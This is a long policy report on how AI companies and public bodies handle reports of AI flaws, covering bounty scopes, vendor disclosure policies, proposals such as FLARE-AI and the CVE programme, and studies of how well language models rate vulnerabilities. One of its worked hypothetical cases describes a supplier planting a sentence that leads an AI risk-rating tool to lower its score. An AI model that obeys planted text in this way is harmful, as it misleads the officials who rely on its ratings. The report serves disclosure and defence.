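
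In October 2025 Google moved AI issues into a dedicated programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are not in scope on their own. Google pays for the effects of an attack, such as changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information or stealing a model's parameters. It told researchers that a reward programme is not the right format for content problems, though it still wants them reported through its products. Neither SecurityWeek nor Kotsovinos and Flynn mention the clause about misclassification in a security control, so the new programme may or may not have kept it.

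Microsoft covers security vulnerabilities and content problems in one document but judges them differently. Security vulnerabilities get a severity rating that depends on the harm. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and important if the user must first click on something. Content problems get no severity rating. Microsoft decides only whether each is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere. One content category covers false, misleading or incomplete material, but only where there is an intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding. Report 3, in which a rating tool learned the wrong lesson about passwords, involves no such intent. Microsoft says the categories are not exhaustive, so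 a report that fits none of them might still be considered.

### Transluce's two categories

All these rules come from companies that receive reports. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had to make a similar distinction for the flaws it finds. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could soon cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. The category includes traditional security bugs and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will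 generally delay publication by no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort at a fix.

Most of what Transluce finds is behavioural flaws, including patterns that undermine a system's reliability, its users' wellbeing or the validity of evaluation results. "Evaluation results" probably refers to tests of AI models, since one of the policy's examples is a model's awareness that it is under evaluation, but a faulty risk rating would still count as a reliability problem. Transluce does not guarantee developers advance notice before it publishes these flaws. It decides case by case, asking whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether keeping the flaw private would help or harm the public. Publicity might, for example, help consumers choose a safer product while giving little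 help to attackers.

These questions are a better guide than the label, and Report 3 could easily change category under them. Few people would defend rating stored passwords as harmless, a dishonest supplier could exploit the error, and a simple rule might correct it. If the same tool's ratings were too generous with no clear pattern, the problem would not meet the condition about a fix and would be classed as a behavioural flaw, even though the officials relying on the tool might be in more danger.

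The policy also lets Transluce withhold advance notice from a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, so a supplier that publishes no rules could learn of its own vulnerability from the news.

### What 264 vendors' policies contain

Piao and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh measured how common these arrangements are. They drew companies from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI-related categories. After merging duplicates, they had 264 vendors, including model developers, makers of generative AI applications and sellers of training infrastructure. They excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on a website. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy or security contact on the vendor's own site, in a standard file that websites use for this purpose, on the main bounty platforms and through search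 engines. They found 168 documents, and no channel at the other 96 companies.

The researchers sorted the text of these documents into 15 elements, such as scope, exclusions and response times. For the 48 vendors whose policies explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they then divided the relevant passages into 422 units of one idea each. Two of the researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 units and reached high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (the measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). One of them coded the rest.

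The study sorts all 264 vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive** vendors, 46 of them or 17%, tell researchers how to report AI vulnerabilities. Nine actively encourage such reports, 29 list AI products or AI vulnerabilities in an ordinary policy, and eight send AI issues to another address with no reward.
- **Silent** vendors, 115 or 44%, have a channel but no rules about AI. A report may still succeed. The coding tool Cursor has patched a prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI.
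- **Restrictive** vendors, 103 or 39%, either refuse AI reports or have no channel.

Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 are companies where the researchers found no channel for reports of any kind. Only seven, under 3% of the sample, expressly exclude AI. (Those seven and the 46 proactive vendors make 53, which doesn't quite match the 48 policies that the study counts as mentioning AI.) The 39% figure is therefore not evidence that the industry has considered AI reports and rejected them.

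The figures on particular problems need even more care, because they are shares of the mentions in policies and not of vendors:

| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

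In places the study gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucinations, but its counts support 45% and 14%. Either way, the figure for hallucinations comes from only seven mentions. At least 257 of the 264 vendors have no published position on hallucinations, so the study doesn't show what most companies would do with Report 3. But nearly all of the few companies that have addressed the question answered no.

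Their most common reason for excluding an AI problem, given in eight cases, was that the finder could not show enough impact. They described the behaviour as expected in seven cases, and cited poor reproducibility in five and low risk in four. They said a patch was impossible in only two, although that argument is prominent in the debate. A lack of impact is often a fair objection for a general chatbot, because a false answer in a user's own session may harm nobody, but it is a poor one for a rating tool, since somebody will use the rating to decide whether software goes onto a military network.

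Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving vendors in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. The policies mostly concern technical attacks, so companies appear to be inviting reports about different problems from the ones the public experiences. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the incident database depends heavily on news reports, which miss security bugs that companies fix quietly.

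The researchers see merit in both positions. They observe that nobody reports it as a bug when a spell-checker corrects the grammar of a false statement, which supports keeping complaints about content out of the security channel. They also think a dedicated safety address lets a company track hallucinations without promising a technical fix. But they find it worrying that companies ship products that, by the companies' own account, nobody can directly fix. A separate address with no deadline could make that easier to accept.

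The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. A poster that Piao and colleagues presented in June 2026 contains only the same results. The sample also omits many smaller firms that build products from other companies' models, a group that would probably include a start-up selling a rating tool.

### The three reports under these rules

Suppose the company that sells the rating tool copied each developer's rules in turn. The likely results would be these:

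| Rules | Report 1: another supplier's scans on screen | Report 2: planted sentence lowers a rating | Report 3: stored passwords rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accept, in the security bounty | Accept if the tool counts as an agent and the trick works half the time | Probably refuse, with a chance under the case-by-case clause |
| Anthropic | Accept | Probably redirect to a safety address | Redirect to a safety address or feedback button |
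| Google, since October 2025 | Accept | Unclear | Redirect to in-product feedback |
| Microsoft | Accept | Accept if there is a specific security impact | Probably refuse |

Report 1 is straightforward under all of these rules. Report 2 is harder than it looks, because several of the rules are written for attackers who want to steal data or take over an account, while the dishonest supplier wants only a better rating. Under OpenAI's rules, much depends on whether producing a rating counts as a harmful action. It plausibly would if a clean result were enough to issue an authorization, as Arrington planned, and less plausibly if the rating were one document among many. A sentence that worked one time in three would also fall short of the 50% threshold, even though a supplier allowed to resubmit its program would need only one success. Google's older rules would have readily accepted Report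 2, since they covered injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects a victim.

How Report 3 is handled depends heavily on how the engineer words it. "The tool rates stored passwords as low" is a complaint about accuracy, which most of these rules would send elsewhere. "Any supplier can leave passwords in its code and still pass" presents the same behaviour as a reliable way to bypass a security control, which Google's older rules arguably covered. A professional bug hunter would know to use the second wording, but an engineer in a military office probably would not, even though the error is equally serious either way.

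Redirecting reports to a separate safety address also has limits. A large developer presumably has staff reading that address, but a small supplier might copy the exclusion without adding a second address, and then no one would receive Report 3. HackerOne's proposal requires the disclosure policy itself to cover errors that affect risk evaluations, and it is unclear whether even Anthropic's pointer to another inbox would satisfy this.

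### One inbox, two teams

Supporters of a single channel can accept nearly all of the argument for separation and reply that one intake point can feed two teams. The security team would handle Reports 1 and 2 and keep them confidential until there is a fix. The team responsible for the model would handle Report 3, measure the error in its own way, and have a duty to warn officials early. The differences in skill, remedy and secrecy all concern what happens after a report arrives, and HackerOne's wording does not require the same staff or timetable for every report.

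OpenAI already works partly in this way. It has two programmes with separate rules, but its safety and security teams triage submissions to the new programme and may reroute them between the two. A report sent to the wrong programme is therefore not necessarily wasted. Microsoft seems to go further. Its security response centre says it cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs them elsewhere, which implies that it takes reports in the other content categories. Piao and colleagues found both designs among the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports. Five had a dedicated AI channel, and three kept a separate track inside an existing programme.

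The objection about workload is harder to answer in this way, because somebody must read a report before passing it on. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that is a good reason to keep complaints about wrong answers out of the security queue. But at a start-up with a dozen engineers, the same person would probably read both inboxes, so a second address would save no time. The supplier could answer Google's point about context simply by putting a "report this rating" button in the tool, which would attach the model version and the scan automatically and send the report to the common queue. The researcher in Report 2, who may have no account, could use the public address.

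However, forwarding may not work between companies. OpenAI can reroute a report because both teams work for OpenAI. If a rating tool runs on another company's model, the second team may belong to that company, whose rules may not cover the tool. Anthropic, for example, excludes from its disclosure policy any system that a third party owns or operates, and tells finders to follow that party's disclosure process.

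## The case for a shared flaw-reporting system across AI companies

A company's disclosure policy covers only that company's products, but a flaw in a language model can appear in every product built on the model. Suppose five companies rent the same model and each builds a rating tool on it. If the model underrates the risk of passwords left in code, all five tools may do the same. An engineer who reports the error to one supplier helps only that supplier's customers. The supplier can correct its own tool, but it may not know who uses the other four, and it gains nothing by helping competitors. Some researchers conclude that AI companies need a shared system for reporting flaws rather than a separate policy for each supplier.

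How much this matters depends on the flaw. The portal bug in Report 1 is specific to one company. The planted sentence in Report 2 might well work on any tool that passes component descriptions to a language model. The password error in Report 3 could affect the other four tools, but they may be fine if the supplier introduced the error itself when it adapted the model.

### Judging a model against its stated purpose

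Companies will struggle to share flaw reports until they agree on what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw by the intent and scope that the supplier states for its product. The intent covers what the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope covers its limits, including known problems that the supplier cannot or will not fix in the next year. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product and not in another.

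The supplier would describe both in an extended model card, a document that covers the whole AI system. One of the paper's examples, a malware detector, is close to a rating tool. Its card might list error rates of one harmless program in a thousand wrongly flagged and one malicious program in ten missed. The scope it lists might include the detector's weakness against packed programs, whose code is compressed or disguised, and a note that the supplier has no plans to change this.

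A report would then go through these steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the card. One sample is enough to file a report. The finder also says whether the error looks like a one-off or a systematic one.
2. The supplier checks that the samples support the report, and can reject it on technical grounds if they do not.
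3. The supplier decides whether the behaviour falls within the scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data, or reject the report because the samples are unrepresentative.
4. The finder can appeal against any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. The supplier can show the panel confidential performance data that the finder may never see.
5. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and periodically tests later versions against them, because an error that disappears from one version can return in another.

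Accepted reports would enter a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures. It is modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own number.

The wording of the card affects which reports the supplier can reject. Suppose the supplier states on a rating tool's card that the tool underrates at most one in 50 dangerous programs. If programs with stored passwords are rare, the tool could underrate all of them and still meet that figure, so the supplier could reject Report 3 as an error within the stated rate. A useful card would need a separate rate for each serious class of weakness. The supplier could also list stored passwords as a known problem outside the tool's scope. It could then reject the report on that basis, but an authorizing official who read the card would know to check for stored passwords another way,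 which might help more than a slow fix.

Rented models are harder to cover. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to mention military risk ratings in its model card, so it could reject Report 3 as outside the model's intent. Cattell and colleagues try to address this with a "common use" clause, which requires the developer to treat an unplanned use as in scope once it passes a set threshold of users or deployments. But a tool with a few thousand government users would probably fall short of any threshold a large developer set.

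The paper is a design and reports no results, though its authors planned a trial at the DEF CON security conference in 2024.

### One form, and a centre to pass it on

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise it. Finders would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report, which records:

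- the system concerned, and when the problem occurred
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help recipients decide what to deal with first
- for bad output, a measure of how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.

The engineer in Report 3 might write that the tool gave a low rating to 46 of 50 programs with stored passwords. Because the form is standard, a second company could act on the report without asking the engineer to write a new one.

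Finders would follow rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, companies would offer a safe harbour that protected finders from account bans and, unless there was evidence that they had broken the rules, from legal action.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive each report and route it to everyone who has a role in the fix, including the suppliers of training data, the model's developer, the services that host it, the makers of apps built on it and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

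In the example of the five rating tools, the Center could use a single report to warn the model's developer, all five suppliers and the Department of War, which no supplier could do alone. But the Center would have to know which products contain the model, and Longpre and Appel concede that companies often build models into products without the public knowing. Unless suppliers told the Center which models they had built on, it would have to guess which suppliers to warn.

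Staff of HackerOne and Bugcrowd were among the co-authors, and the summary recommends both companies' platforms to AI companies for receiving reports. People from Google and Microsoft also took part, so the plan is partly the work of insiders.

### FLARE-AI

A group led by several of the same researchers has since built part of this. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about any general-purpose AI system and choose who should receive it. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems:

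- **AI companies:** Anthropic's form on HackerOne, Google's form for AI bugs, and two from OpenAI, one for content and one for security.
- **Security bodies:** CISA, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, and ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems that the nonprofit MITRE maintains.
- **Databases and others:** the AI Vulnerability Database, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository of AI controversies, Mozilla's 0DIN bounty platform, and a reporting framework from the OECD, which does not yet have a public form.

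The researchers found five problems. Many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw. The reporting systems differed in what they accept and how they classify it. Their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, yet most identified the model only by name. Developers also need to know the version and whether the finder reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Eight of the 12 systems had some way to share reports with other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors. Finally, few of the systems gave any guidance on flaws involving sexual images of children, even though holding the evidence can itself be a crime.

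FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw. Finders first answer three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it involves such material, the site stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear and whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system and the problem.

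This suits a finder who cannot tell what caused an error. The engineer in Report 3 would have to say whether a dishonest supplier could exploit the error, which is fairly easy to answer, but not whether an attack, a bug or the model's training caused it. The definition of a flaw is also broader than in Cattell and colleagues' scheme because it includes violations of an *implicit* policy, so a supplier could not keep a report out by writing a narrow card. The supplier could still ignore the report, since FLARE-AI delivers reports and does not rule on them.

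Between June and August 2025, the researchers showed early versions of the form to 49 people from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, three for HackerOne or Bugcrowd, 14 for universities and one for CISA. The security researchers in the group used the prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier, then described the experience. They wanted an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer and a place to explain each uploaded file. Other participants also asked for changes, and the final form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

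These sessions made the form easier to use, but they do not show that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The researchers leave reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work, and do not compare FLARE-AI with any of the 12 existing systems in use. The evidence that flaws spread between models is also stronger for some cases than others. The paper cites a 2023 study of attacks that get past models' safeguards, which is more relevant to Report 2 than to an error in ordinary use like Report 3.

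The site was a demonstration when it opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download.

### Whether a coordination centre exists

CERT/CC has coordinated the handling of ordinary security vulnerabilities among many suppliers since 1988. In 2020 it began running VINCE, an online platform where finders, suppliers and coordinators could work on a case together. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports into VINCE. CERT/CC and a specialist AI team then review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. This is the closest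 existing arrangement to the proposed Center, though the university doesn't say how many AI flaws have gone through it.

SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that on 17 September CISA launched a replacement for VINCE that the agency hosts and manages itself. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI connects to the new system. CISA describes the replacement as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE number, which would leave out many accuracy failures.

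The government also has an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but it handles software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, not errors made by AI. President Trump's executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to form it with CISA, the National Security Agency and willing companies to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said that it was already taking in vulnerabilities. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA said in August that Gold Eagle screens the growing number of reports that AI tools generate, removes duplicates and opens VINCE cases for those that qualify. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep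 skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises overblown even for software bugs, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

No centre therefore appears to coordinate reports of the full range of AI flaws. Report 1 could go through the existing system if several organisations ran the same portal software, and Report 2 probably could. Whether the system accepted Report 3 would depend on whether reviewers saw the tool's blind spot as a way past a security control. If Congress enacts the Pentagon programme in the House's defence bill, that programme would accept Report 3 more readily.

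### How the CVE programme treats AI flaws

MITRE maintains the CVE catalogue with CISA's backing. Several hundred organisations, many of them software suppliers, can assign numbers to vulnerabilities within their own area, and MITRE handles disputes. Only exploitable weaknesses qualify for a number. Once a vulnerability has one, the product's users can look it up and security software can check for it automatically.

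Cattell and colleagues describe three early cases in their 2024 paper. Two entered the catalogue: a weakness in a Proofpoint system, whose classification scores could help an attacker build a copy of the underlying machine-learning model, and a flaw that let an attacker run code through a language-model application. In the third case, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to judge whether a program was malicious. CERT/CC published a formal note about the problem, but it received no number in the catalogue.

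The 2019 Cylance case is the closest precedent for a flaw in a rating tool. Cylance's product judged software, and it had a blind spot that malicious programs could exploit. The CVE catalogue didn't list the flaw, even though attackers could clearly use it. CERT/CC warned people anyway, so a coordinator can be useful without a CVE number, though one case doesn't establish a rule. Longpre and colleagues still counted only two machine-learning entries in the catalogue in 2026, but they cited the same two cases, so the count is probably out of date.

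The programme has since tried to clarify its position. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees it, describe a draft playbook on when a vulnerability in an AI product should get a CVE number. The playbook focuses on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The working group behind it said that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA goes further, arguing that giving a CVE number to an individual model is usually the wrong scope because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. NVIDIA has an interest in that answer because it sells AI hardware and software, but the argument fits Report 2 quite well, since the supplier chose to feed the model text that any vendor could write.

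It fits Report 3 badly. If all five tools inherit the error from the model, five application entries would hide the common cause, while everyone could have learned of it from one entry for the model. The error might not qualify for either kind of entry because it is an accuracy failure.

Most of the CVE Program's recent work on AI is about using AI to find bugs. It held a forum on the subject in July 2026, according to its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), and a six-month pilot would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for vulnerabilities their models discover. This focus is understandable given the volume of reports. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by 18 September and a forecast of about 96,000 for the year. A programme under that pressure seems unlikely to volunteer to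 catalogue inaccurate answers as well.

### Who would pay, and who would obey

Longpre and Appel do not name a funder for their Center. The CVE programme shows the risk of depending on a single funder. In 2025 it nearly lost its government funding before a last-minute reprieve, and critics called it a single point of failure, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). A centre for AI flaws would accept a wider range of reports than the CVE programme and might need more staff per report, because somebody has to judge whether a model's error is real.

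AI companies could fund the shared system, but they would then be paying the body that publicises their mistakes. Another model is CERT/CC, which belongs to a research centre that the Department of War sponsors and Carnegie Mellon operates. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that such centres must be free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry, which makes companies more willing to trust them with secrets. The centres must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. For rating tools, the sponsor is also the customer, so this disclosure would help warnings reach authorizing officials but might discourage a supplier from admitting a flaw.

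It is also unclear whether suppliers would accept a centre's rulings. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that taking the final decision away from the supplier departs significantly from the way suppliers issue CVE numbers for their own products. They point out that MITRE, HackerOne and Bugcrowd already settle disputes, but those arrangements work among companies that chose to join. The CVE Program's new *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* preserves some of the suppliers' authority by barring an AI company from issuing a number for a product whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. For other products, the AI company can publish after 72 hours if no other authority has done so.

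That last rule offers a modest alternative to binding judgments. A panel could record that a finder had shown a flaw and that the supplier disagreed, and let customers draw their own conclusions. The panel would have little power over the maker of a consumer chatbot but more over a company whose main customer is the Pentagon, which could also make participation a condition of purchase.

Most of these difficulties are smaller for rating tools than for AI in general. The Department knows, or can find out, which tools its offices use and which models they run on. It has a budget, authority over its suppliers and a reason to want the warnings. A centre limited to tools that inform the Department's own authorizations would be far easier to set up than one for the whole industry. Somebody would still have to tell banks or hospitals about any error that also affected them.

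### A store of unfixed flaws

A centre that delays publication must keep the flaws secret in the meantime, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids much of this danger because the finder can create a report and send it to chosen recipients without the site keeping a copy. A full coordination centre cannot do the same, because it needs a record of who knows about a flaw, who has fixed it and when the delay ends.

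A list of blind spots in the Pentagon's rating tools would be useful to any supplier with something to hide, and the government might not keep it secure. In May 2026, a reporter asked CISA about keys to its own cloud systems that were in a public code repository. CISA now hosts the platform that holds many vulnerability reports, though nothing suggests that any of them leaked.

Long delays make the problem worse, and attackers with AI tools may find the same flaws independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, in response to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. Five suppliers and a model developer would struggle to agree on a fix in 30 days, especially if it meant retraining the model. A private warning to officials about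 Report 3 could go out before they agreed.

FLARE-AI has a smaller version of this problem. It preselects recipients, which can include public incident databases. An engineer in a military office would have to notice and remove those databases, and probably could not send details of an internal tool through a public website anyway.

### What the shared system needs from each company

A coordinator can only pass a report to somebody who will read it. FLARE-AI uses companies' existing email addresses and software connections, so it can do little for the 96 AI vendors where Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel. In the CISA incident, an agency that coordinates other people's disclosures had no clear channel for reports about its own problems. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the researcher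 who found the keys got no answer to nine emails. He also tried CISA's disclosure platform, but it was meant for vulnerabilities affecting the wider community, not for problems at CISA itself.

Some of the other parts also have to come from the supplier. A centre cannot promise that a supplier won't sue, so safe harbour has to be in the supplier's policy. Only the supplier can write the card describing what its tool is for. It may also be the only one with a record of which programs the tool has rated, and without that record nobody can tell officials which approvals to reconsider.

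Longpre and Appel seem to accept this, since they ask every AI provider to publish a disclosure policy and run its own reporting programme that covers more than security. HackerOne asked the Department to require something close to this for rating tools, but its letter includes no duty to tell either officials or the model's developer about a flaw. A duty to tell both would do part of a centre's job before one exists.

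## How AI tools misjudge risk, and whether outsiders can find the errors

HackerOne's proposal assumes that AI tools misjudge risk often enough to matter and that people outside the supplier can notice when they do. There appear to be no published error rates for the tools that the Pentagon uses or plans to use. But researchers have tested language models on the jobs such tools would do: rating the severity of known vulnerabilities, finding flaws in code, and checking documents against security requirements. The models made many mistakes at all three. When they rated severity, they overstated the danger far more often than they understated it, which is the opposite of the error in Report 3.

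### Rating known vulnerabilities

Most severity ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and how badly an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which determines whether the vulnerability is labeled Low, Medium, High or Critical. One wrong answer can change the label.

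*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, in 30 combinations of model and prompt style, on 240 reports from the bug bounty platform Huntr. The finder and the software's vendor had already agreed on the eight answers for each report. The best combinations gave the right label to 49.58% of the reports, while a program that always answered "Medium" would have scored 39.17%. Extra training on other reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

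Depending on the combination, the models scored between 45% and 91% of the reports too high, and between 7% and 48% too low. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports that deserved a Low rating. Overrating is safer than underrating, but if a tool labels most problems High, officials cannot use its ratings to decide what to fix first.

Most of these models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best ones on sale at the end of 2026. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities, provides better evidence about a recent model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities but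 only 62.4% to be High or Critical, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

Maintainers of the affected software disagreed with the model more strongly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers distrust a model's own ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, in a smaller set of 27 findings with CVE numbers, the model overrated 13 and underrated one.

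These samples are much better at revealing overrating than underrating. Anthropic's reviewers looked only at findings that the model had rated serious, and the model had rated 23 of the 27 findings with CVE numbers High or Critical. A dangerous flaw that the model had rated Low would almost never have been reviewed. Officials using a government tool could likewise miss programs it had underrated if they looked closely only at the ones it flagged.

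A larger study, *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), did not select cases this way. It tested six models on the eight CVSS questions for more than 31,000 entries in the CVE catalogue. The best model, GPT-5, was right 79% of the time on average, but the score depends on all eight answers. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for about 15% of the vulnerabilities. The errors are probably related, so the true share is probably higher.

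The models also tended to fail on the same cases. All six misjudged the harm to availability for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. When the researchers trained another program to combine the six models' answers, average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. A supplier therefore can't remove most of these errors by comparing several models' answers.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment in which 68% of participants changed their ratings when they reassessed the same vulnerabilities. Feng and colleagues examined four reports that also had scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and three of those scores differed from the ones agreed on Huntr. Some of the models' "errors" are therefore defensible judgments, but ordinary disagreement between people would not explain why the errors are so consistently overestimates.

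### Finding flaws in code

If a tool misses a flaw, rather than overrating it, the official doesn't know there is anything to rate. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had six models search the code of four add-ons for the website software WordPress, each of which had a recently published vulnerability. They gave each model five different prompts and ran every search three times.

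| Model | Searches that found the known vulnerability | Same outcome in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in exactly 35% of searches in every run, but half of its searches succeeded in some runs and failed in others. An official who looked only at the overall rate would think the model was stable. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it kept missing the same vulnerabilities. No model found the vulnerability in the fourth add-on.

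The study tested only four vulnerabilities, so it is better evidence of repeatability than of how many flaws a model would find in general. Newer models find far more. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in the WordPress test.

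False alarms are the other kind of error. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 150 pieces of code, some vulnerable and some harmless. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable samples but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. These figures need some caution because the researchers' own security model had the fewest false alarms. False alarms also seem to vary a lot between projects. Fewer than one in ten of the serious findings that Anthropic's reviewers checked were false, but Garrity reports that only one of the five that curl's maintainer received was a confirmed vulnerability.

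Repeated AI scans of the same code can report quite different problems. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of the same scan on the same copy of Pillow, a widely used image-processing library, with GPT-5 mini used to judge suspicious code. Each run reported between 125 and 147 problems. Together the runs flagged 243 places in the code, but only 56 of these appeared in all ten.

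Repeating a scan does help to separate real flaws from noise. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models with a scanner sold by the security company Snyk. Of the flaws that both a model and Snyk's scanner reported, 85% turned up in all five of the model's runs, compared with only 14% of the models' other reports. A supplier could run a scan several times and give more weight to whatever recurs. This would not help with the mistake in Report 3, which the tool would make in every run.

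### Checking compliance documents

Much of the evidence behind an authorization consists of documents. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, tested whether models could correctly classify 1,007 security controls from NIST's catalogue as fully, partly or not covered by an organisation's written policies. They used the policies of two real organisations, and two security researchers worked out the correct answers.

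The best system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It first searched the policies for relevant passages, then judged whether they were enough, and got 91% of the answers right for one organisation and 85% for the other. When the researchers gave the same model the policies without the search step, it got only 55% and 52% right, so accuracy can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself.

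Most of the better models' remaining errors involved controls that the policies only partly covered. If a tool rates such a control as fully covered, the reviewer gets what Saha and Shukla call false assurance, whereas a tool that reports gaps in a fully covered control creates unnecessary work. An overall accuracy figure counts both kinds of error equally, so a buyer would need a separate figure for each.

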